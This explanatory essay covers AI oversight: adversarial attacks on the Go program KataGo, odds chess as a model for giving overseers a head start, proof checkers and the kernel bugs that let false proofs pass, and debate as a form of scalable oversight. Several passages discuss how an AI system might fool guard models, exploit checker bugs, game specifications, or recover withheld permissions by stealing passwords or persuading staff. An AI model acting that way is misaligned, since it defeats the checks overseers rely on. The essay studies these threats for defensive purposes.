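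Nobody is sure why KataGo made this mistake. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activity was similar in layer 25 but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. This shows roughly where the network treats rings differently, but not why it misjudges them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned to judge whether a group is safe from nearby stones, using a method that fails when the group is large.

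KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move. Researchers measure this in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it.

The adversary is bad at Go. Most amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this rock-paper-scissors pattern, because they place all players on a single scale. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. A large Elo gap predicts how a player will do against typical opponents, but not against one that has specialised in beating it.

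### Searching longer

Longer searches made KataGo harder to beat but didn't make it safe. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when it used ten million. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each setting, so the true win rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even at 58%, KataGo would lose most games despite a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits and did no better with more, which suggests that it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

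The network that misjudges rings also chooses which lines KataGo's search explores and estimates who is winning. The search can therefore repeat the same mistake thousands of times unless it follows a line far enough to reach the capture. An AI guard may likewise reach the same wrong conclusion even if it spends longer on each decision.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other superhuman programs without training it further. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the adversary was a very weak player, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

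Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying the adversary's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent. Other players have since used the attack successfully against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

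An attacker can thus study a program that anyone can download, then use what they learn against one they have never seen. Keeping an AI guard private offers limited protection if its developers trained it in much the same way as a public model.

Professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and apparently none of them had noticed the weakness. But once a machine had found it, people could understand and exploit it themselves. Defenders may likewise be able to learn from an AI system's discoveries, even ones they would never have made.

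### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon became almost harmless, losing all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

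Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, beginning with Wu's, which had by then given KataGo more than twice as much practice on rings. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The same adversary won 27% at 65,536 visits (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Board*), so the extra practice and search together helped a good deal.

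Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones where KataGo would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the recapture. Tseng and colleagues call this the *gift attack*. In February 2024 Wu added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers responded with an adversary that built bigger rings, and it beat the May 2024 network in more than half of their games.

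Researchers also trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new KataGo learned to beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against, but newly trained ones still beat it.

Finally, the researchers changed the type of network. The Go programs that had lost to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The researchers trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it played about as well as the best humans, but it also lost to a cyclic attack. They now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that trains against a copy of itself gets little pressure to correct a mistake they both make.

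These are the main results that Tseng and colleagues report for the three defences:

| Program attacked | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
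| KataGo after the arms race | Last adversary in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for the December 2023 network, so even the 512-visit results against it involve a superhuman opponent.

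Defending against known attacks took relatively little computing power. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to beat them. But an attacker needs only one attack that the defender hasn't seen, and what KataGo learned from one shape of ring carried over poorly to another, even though people find the shapes about equally easy to handle. Repairing flaws one at a time therefore does little to help overseers who must prevent every failure.

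### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are more than two years old, and KataGo has continued to train. The May 2024 network appears to be the latest with published attack results. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed adversarial policies among the ways to exploit KataGo, but it cited the earlier research and did not test a newer network.

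In 2026 KataGo gained support for transformers, which generally play better for the same amount of computing. The vision transformer's losses suggest that this change won't remove the blind spot on its own. Still, a network with two more years of training on rings may be much harder to attack, so the 2024 win rates may not apply to today's program. The history does show that KataGo's developers had not fixed a specific, well-understood flaw after more than a year, even though the game has simple rules.

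### Is KataGo superhuman?

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman. A post on the forum LessWrong, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, disputes this because strong human players beat the strongest programs.

The two sides mostly disagree about which task "superhuman" refers to. KataGo is superhuman at winning ordinary games, in which both players try to play good Go, but the versions that researchers attacked were not superhuman at resisting an opponent who had studied their weaknesses, because they made losing blunders that a human would have avoided. A model used for security has to expect such opponents, so its record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how well it would guard a system.

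Researchers measure this weakness by *exploitability*, which is how much worse a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it than a perfect player would. Nobody can calculate it for Go because the game has about 10^172 possible positions. A successful adversary establishes only a minimum for exploitability, and if an adversary fails, a better one might still succeed.

The LessWrong discussion also raises the question of how many flaws KataGo has. It might have one or two bugs that a little extra training could fix, or there might always be a new exploit to find, no matter how many problems its developers fix. The 2024 experiments suggest an answer in between. Most of the reliable attacks used rings, so they may exploit a single misunderstanding, but training on many examples did not correct it. The passing trick and the gift attack show that KataGo had other flaws too.

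### Blind spots in attackers and guards

A defender may be able to beat a superhuman AI system by finding a blind spot, even without matching its general ability. But an attacker can do the same to an AI model that the defender uses as a guard, such as one that reads proposed code changes and blocks dangerous ones.

Who benefits from these attacks depends largely on who has access to the opponent. Wang and colleagues needed a frozen copy of KataGo and many practice games against it. Developers have both for their own AI system, but perhaps not for the one an outside attacker is using. The attacker may be able to download or rent the model that guards the company. An AI system inside the company has less chance to practise, but if the model guarding against it is a copy of the same model, the two probably share many weaknesses.

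Even with a copy of the system, a defender has to find the right kind of flaw. In Go, any flaw that leads to a bad enough blunder is enough to beat the player. But a hostile AI system that is easy to trick into writing nonsense may still be excellent at breaking into servers, so its overseers need a flaw they can use to stop the break-in.

Defenders can also make their guards harder to study. Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim never changed, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that defenders might update it while the attacker is still learning. A company could investigate repeated near misses and limit how often outsiders can test its guard. Adding more guards may help less than hoped, since the cyclic attack worked against at least six Go programs from different developers.

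### Starting a rook ahead

KataGo lost games to Pelrine even with a nine-stone head start, which shows that a head start doesn't protect a player with a serious blind spot. But it can help a weaker player a lot against an opponent that has no such weakness, or none that anyone has found.

In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play slow games for prize money against Leela, an open-source chess program. They played over the internet against versions of Leela adapted for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. For decades, chess players had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer.

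Counting draws as half a point, Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating 155 points higher, or 2321. The international chess federation, FIDE, requires a rating of 2300 for its FIDE Master title, so Leela played at that level even without a rook. The true figure may be higher, because most of the opponents were aged 12 to 23 and ratings often lag behind young players' improvement.

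The five humans who won simplified the position until their extra material decided the game. Leela won by keeping the board so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. It gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, then usually won through the opponent's further small errors. The chess website Lichess uses a strong program to score the accuracy of a player's moves. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90–92%.

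The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a human would need a rating of about 2400 (typical of an International Master) to score 50% against Leela when it starts without a rook, and about 2600 (typical of a strong grandmaster) when it starts without a knight. When Leela starts without both knights, the required rating is closer to 2000. The knight estimates are based on very few slow games, two with one knight missing and five with both missing.

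An overseer would want to win far more than half the time. By the Elo formula, scoring 99% takes a lead of about 800 points. A player would need a rating of around 3200 to do that with an extra rook, and no human has reached 2900. The formula may be unreliable for such lopsided contests, but an overseer clearly needs a much bigger head start to be safe than to make the contest fair.

### Why Stockfish does worse without its queen

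The blogger titotal, who writes about AI risk, beat the chess program Stockfish in a game where Stockfish started without its queen. Stockfish's developers describe it as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. The win doesn't show that a large head start makes an opponent's intelligence irrelevant.

But Stockfish is the wrong program for testing play without a queen, because it searches for moves that work against the best replies. Without a queen, every move loses against the best replies, and Stockfish isn't designed to choose the one a human would find hardest to answer. It may reject a trap that would catch most people because its search finds the way out.

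Volunteers built the odds versions of Leela by training a network to play with missing pieces and adjusting the search to allow for an opponent who will make mistakes, an adjustment the project calls *search contempt*. In fast games, a human now needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master to break even with a Leela that starts without a queen.

Leela's model of its opponents is still crude. It assumes they are all good enough to score 50%, so it often allows weaker players an early draw. Even so, it does far better than a program that assumes perfect play. The adversary that beat KataGo had the same kind of advantage, since it chose its moves based on what KataGo would actually do.

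Anyone who uses Stockfish to work out a safe head start will therefore set it too low. Modern AI models learn from a great deal of human writing, which includes plenty of evidence of the mistakes people make, so an AI system trying to get past human overseers might resemble Leela more than Stockfish.

### More time to think

The Leela project also compared the Jerusalem results with fast games. Leela had played 59 games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at a fast pace in both, so the difference of nearly 600 points is a rough measure of how much the extra time helped the humans.

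In a 60-move game, a human gets two hours in the slow format and five minutes in the fast one. A player who would otherwise expect to score about 3% could break even with 24 times as long to think. If every doubling of the time helped equally, each would be worth about 130 rating points.

However, world-class grandmasters played the fast games, while the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably underrated. If they were underrated, Leela's performance in Jerusalem was better than calculated, and the gain from extra time was smaller than 600 points.

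### Two stones and five hours

Shin Jin-seo had both kinds of help in his July 2026 match against KataGo. He began each game with two extra stones on the board, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. He also had five hours to think per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), these terms were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

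Shin lost the first game badly and then changed his strategy. In the second, he chose an opening that settled a large area early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He thought at one point that he was losing, but won by 4.5 points. He won the last game, which had no big fights, by 11.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts his chance of winning at the start of that game at 99%, though he had lost the first game with the same two-stone head start. The figure is presumably a Go program's estimate, which would assume that both sides play equally well from then on.

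Pelrine used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo without any head start, years before Shin beat it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* nevertheless describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Shin's approach was almost the opposite of Pelrine's. As 羊城晚报 explains, when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human players can be nearly certain that it has a good reply ready, so they avoid the fight. Such caution is sensible against a player that rarely blunders, but it would also stop them from noticing when KataGo has left a ring undefended by mistake.

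### What overseers can control

Overseers can give themselves a head start over an AI system inside their own organisation. Withholding a permission is somewhat like removing a chess piece, since it leaves the system with fewer ways to attack. Overseers can also require approval for important actions, which gives people hours to study a plan the system produced in seconds. If they pause the system during the review, it can't use those hours to plan its next step.

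Once they were ahead, Shin and the Jerusalem players tried to simplify the game. An organisation can do the same by shutting down services it doesn't need and refusing changes too complicated to review. It has to insist on simplicity, because a system that benefits from complexity has no reason to offer anything simpler.

Overseers can't use odds chess to work out how much of an advantage their restrictions give them. The Leela project can estimate that a missing rook is worth about four pawns because people have played its odds versions a million times. No such record exists for withholding an AI system's permission to send email or install software. An AI system might also recover what its overseers withheld by stealing a password or persuading an employee to help, while Leela can replace a missing piece only by promoting a pawn, where its opponent can see it.

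Extra time helps only if thinking for longer would reveal the problem. Chess masters know all the rules, so they can use two hours to calculate where a move leads. More time would not help a reviewer who lacks a fact that the answer depends on, like the 11th-century observer of the air conditioner. Similarly, thousands of times more search did not make up for KataGo's lack of understanding of rings.

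Defenders have much less control over outside attackers, who can use as much computing power as they can afford and attack whenever they like. A company can limit login attempts or what a stolen account can do, but it can't limit a criminal's AI system to 20 seconds of computation.

A head start that is large enough against one AI system may be too small against its successor. The Leela project expects its odds versions to improve much faster than programs are improving at ordinary chess. Companies also have a reason to grant their systems more permissions as the systems become more useful, which shrinks the head start when overseers need a larger one. Overseers would have to test the head start again with each new model, using opponents trained to exploit human mistakes.

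## Checking an answer without understanding how it was found

A head start has to grow as the opponent improves, but some checks don't need to be strengthened, because a wrong answer fails them no matter how clever its author is. The rules of Go were such a check on AlphaGo's results. Mathematicians and programmers have similar checks that cover much more than games.

### Multiplying is easier than factoring

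The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. To find them, you could divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a prime goes in exactly, which happens on the 23rd attempt, at 83. If somebody tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication.

The difference between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. For a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, trying the primes in order would take more than 10^290 divisions. Far better methods exist, but nobody has publicly factored a product of two primes that large. Checking the answer by schoolbook multiplication takes 300 × 300 = 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in under a thousandth of a second.

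An overseer can check a claimed factorization of 8,051 by multiplying the factors, without knowing how the AI found them. The product of 83 and 97 is 8,051, so that answer passes. A wrong answer such as 83 × 96 fails, however capable the AI is. The multiplication doesn't show that 83 and 97 are prime, so an overseer who needs prime factors needs a second test.

The *P versus NP* problem is whether everything that is efficient to verify is also efficient to compute, as Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally puts it. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

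Some claims can't be checked with a simple calculation. "This program never leaks a password" is a claim about every possible input, so running the program a few times won't confirm it. The program's author would have to supply a proof.

### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* is a program that decides whether a proof follows the rules of logic. Lean, which both mathematicians and AI companies use, works roughly like this:

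1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean's own language, and defines any terms that Lean's library doesn't already contain.
2. The author, human or AI, writes the proof. This usually consists of short commands, which Lean expands into an argument with every inference spelled out.
3. A small core program, the *kernel*, compares each inference with a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.
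4. A separate command lists the *axioms* on which the proof relies, meaning whatever it assumes without proof. Three are standard.

A proof assistant can tolerate mistakes in the software that expands its commands, because its kernel checks the resulting proof and should reject any bad argument. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because if a model hallucinates, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

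A person still has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, a supposedly machine-verified proof of P ≠ NP, adds two axioms, so Lean's acceptance shows only that the conclusion follows if both are true as written. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean users' forum, estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

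A dishonest author can also, for example, change the notation so that a theorem appears to state something it doesn't. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The overseer first writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer, and checks that it proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

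### What the VP ≠ VNP proof establishes

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP by an internal research version of its Claude model. OpenAI published another proof less than four hours later. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed the conjecture in 1979.

Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) describes the two similar formulas that the conjecture is about. Both use a square table of numbers and every product that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The *permanent* adds all these products, while the *determinant* adds half of them and subtracts the other half. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 and the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2.

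The determinant and the permanent of a 20-by-20 table are each defined using about 2.4 × 10^18 products of its entries. The determinant has a shortcut that takes several thousand operations, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Roughly, VP is the collection of formulas that have such shortcuts, and VNP is a collection that includes both VP and the permanent.

The proof shows that as the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed eventually exceeds any fixed power of its size. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody had previously proved that an m-by-m table needs more than about m² log m operations, which is not much more than the number of entries.

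Anthropic released a 70-page paper credited only to Claude, along with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no mathematician had checked the proof at that point. Lean had checked it, which establishes that the final theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the files.

The definitions matter because a mistake in one could make the theorem trivial. If somebody accidentally defined VP as an empty class, Lean would accept a very short proof that VP and VNP differ. People can rule this out by comparing the definitions with Valiant's, without reading most of the 73,000 lines.

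Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the 70-page paper explains the argument correctly, because Lean doesn't check the paper. The theorem doesn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate zeros and ones in ways other than adding and multiplying. The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade said that P versus NP would still need new methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The theorem also doesn't show that any encryption is secure.

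Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with Claude. It left even less for a human to read, because it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no paper setting out the argument (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

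Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped check a proof that Claude had helped find. An overseer who distrusted Claude shouldn't rely on those checks alone. But dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved the library's statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the result within about a day.

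### Errors in the checkers

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that got past a proof checker. Kleppmann had written in December 2025 that it was "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" one. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, you will always reach 1.

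The disproof passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a missing check. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel that included that check but had an unrelated bug, which the false proof also exploited. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

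On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be derived. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report. But the false proof had already been public for three days, and an overseer who had used the same checkers to approve something irreversible would have found out too late. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that even comparator was vulnerable.

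Independent kernels protect well against accidents, because two programmers rarely make the same mistake, but less well against an attacker who searches each kernel for a different mistake. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them. A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another bug in Lean's kernel, though that one didn't affect comparator (Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026)).

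Other flaws lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof that exploits a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof checkers have also had bugs that let false proofs through.

Proof checking is still useful despite these bugs. A kernel is small, anyone can try to break it, and each repair applies to every future proof. Lean now also comes with kernels that have been the subject of formal proofs. An overseer facing a superhuman author is much better off defending a few thousand lines of fixed code than judging millions of lines of new argument. But the kernel is ordinary software that may contain more bugs, and the author may be better at finding them than the kernel's developers.

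### Running an attack and reading one

Checking an answer can also take longer than finding it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened by using 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Neither attack threatens any system in use.

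The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. It was relatively easy to trust because researchers could run it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the same kind of test for an attack on a weakened version of the cipher LEA, which involves choosing a random key, running the attack and checking whether it recovers the key. An attack that didn't work would almost never produce the right key, so even someone who knew no cryptography could be confident of the result.

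Nobody can run the AES attack, because the target would have to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. Researchers had to check the argument instead. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to gain confidence in it. They weren't experts in cryptography and spent several hundred hours learning enough to judge it. Specialists might have been quicker, but an overseer won't always have specialists available, and the system could produce another such result the following week.

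Whoever produces an answer can sometimes also make it easy to check. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took people months to verify in the 1990s. In 2026, Claude produced a version for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). At 13 million lines, it is longer than anyone would want to read, but a computer can check it. Overseers could likewise refuse to act on a difficult result until the system has put it into a form they can check.

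### Proving that software is correct

To prove a program correct, you need a *specification*, a precise statement of how the program must behave. Programmers normally test a program on only some of its possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them, including any that a superhuman attacker might think of.

seL4 is the core of an operating system, which keeps programs on the same machine apart. One proof shows that its C code meets its specification, and further proofs show that a correctly configured system stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. These proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and they don't cover timing leaks, where one program infers a secret from how long another takes.

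CompCert is a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it one of the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale. Its proof guarantees that the translated program does what the source code specifies. If the source code contains a security flaw, the translated program will contain it too.

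Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025). CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler (Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*, 2025).

AI has made formal proofs about software much easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. They started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the code wouldn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes, rather than just the inputs tested. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для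 формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that the work exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The guarantee covers only 239 specified entry points on a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Compiling the same library for a different processor produces different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. A library that never crashes could still give the wrong answer or send private data to the wrong person.

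### Flaws outside the proved part

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the program over a weekend. The author removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up if it knew the code was verified.

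After more than 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find a serious one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software on which every compiled Lean program depends. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip if its header gave the size of its data as several exabytes. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads file headers, and it tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size.

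Similarly, in 2011 researchers generated random C programs to look for compiler bugs, and found some in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The proofs worked as intended in both cases, but an attacker will look for flaws in the unproved parts, and a more capable attacker will search them more thoroughly.

The proof may not be about the program that people run. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a team proved that a simplified model of some financial software was sound, and only later proved that the actual C++ function did the same thing as the model. In another case, the Ethereum Foundation examined a claim that developers had verified the "correctness" of a set of computer instructions, and concluded that the developers had proved a narrower property for only some of the instructions.

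### When the specification is wrong

Suppose you want a program that sorts a list of names, and your specification only requires the output to be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same names as the input rules that program out. But a program that meets both requirements could still take a century to finish or email the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids these too.

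On its own, the lean-zip theorem has the same weakness, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

Experts make such mistakes often. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks in which models write code and prove it correct. They found arguable errors in the reference specifications for 80 tasks, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. These were small programs with carefully written specifications, so finding errors in half of them is alarming. Specifications for important systems usually get much more scrutiny, but they are far harder to write. The audit also suggests that AI can help, since the agents found mistakes that the creators had missed.

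The *specification gap* is the difference between what a specification requires and what people want. A proof can't close this gap because it takes the specification as given. People have to judge whether the specification is right, and an overseer may be no better at that than at judging code.

### Requiring proofs from AI systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the way to control AI systems smarter than people, because even a superintelligence can't do something mathematically impossible. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the required specification. Because it is hard to prove things about neural networks, AI would help turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code with proofs.

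*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader version with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof might give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

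Critics reply that harm has no agreed specification. People can state exactly what it means to sort a list, but not what it means to manipulate a voter or damage an economy. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) also objects that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model connecting the symbols to that world. To prove that a new strand of DNA couldn't hurt anyone, you would need a far better model of the human body than biologists have.

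Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with specifications narrower than a full account of human values, which supporters don't claim anyone can write. For instance, a laboratory's DNA synthesiser could refuse any order that lacks a valid signature from an authorised biologist. Programmers can specify that rule precisely and prove that the machine's software obeys it, without having to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having the system switch to a safe fallback if the world stops behaving as the model predicts.

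This answer seems good but incomplete, because the biologist still has to decide which orders to sign, and the AI system may know more biology than they do. The system might also persuade the biologist to sign, or find a supplier whose machines don't have the rule. Proofs seem most useful for the barriers around an AI system, where the specification can be a short list of permitted actions. They are much less useful for the open-ended work that people want AI systems to do inside those barriers.

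### Passing the test and failing its purpose

A careless author uses gaps in a specification only by accident, but a capable author whose sole aim is to pass the check may look for them, because the easiest program that meets the specification may not be the useful one.

Developers have a reason to train models against proof checkers, which give a clear score for every attempt, but this training also rewards models for fooling the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, describes a bet on whether this will happen with Lean. The bettor who expects it argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. The post says it is unclear whether OpenAI staff went looking for all the Lean bugs the company reported, or whether some turned up during training. Rute wrote at the end of 2025 that models had rarely exploited Lean's quirks. He described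 one simple trick, putting contradictory assumptions before a theorem so that anything follows from them.

Overseers can make a check harder to game by writing the specification themselves before the system starts work, and by not letting the system edit the tests. They can also specify which resources a program may access, as well as what it should produce. For example, a sorting program with no network access can't send email, even if it contains code to do so.

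The program's permitted outputs still need to be checked. If an AI system writes a plan for reorganising a hospital's computers, software can confirm that the plan stays within budget and leaves no machine disconnected. But a person or another AI system will have to judge whether the plan also makes the computers easier to break into next year.

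## Weaker judges over stronger systems

An overseer judging a plan for a hospital's computers has no fixed test to run, and may know less about networks than the AI system that wrote the plan. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. Most of these methods give the overseer other AI systems as advisers, so the overseer has to decide how much to trust an adviser that knows more than they do.

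### Questions that only an honest expert can answer

Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend says that two balls that look identical to you are red and green. You hold one in each hand, put them behind your back, and secretly toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then you bring them out and ask whether you swapped. If the balls differ in colour, your friend will be right every time. If they don't, your friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

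This is an *interactive proof*, a procedure in which a judge of limited ability questions an expert they don't trust. Greater ability doesn't help a dishonest friend, because the right answer depends on a coin toss that only you saw. Computer scientists have found interactive proofs for many mathematical claims that would take far too long to check directly. But each proof needs an exact claim and questions that only an honest expert could answer, and nobody has found such questions for the claim "this plan is safe".

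### Two experts on opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, which may alert the judge to errors that the judge would never have found alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. Suppose that two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a long calculation:

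1. Alice does the whole calculation and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts her answer or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, by looking at its output and its two inputs.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can win by naming it. If every step is right, Bob has no error to name. For a calculation with s simple steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which cover Bob's choice of step and the three values involved. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more.

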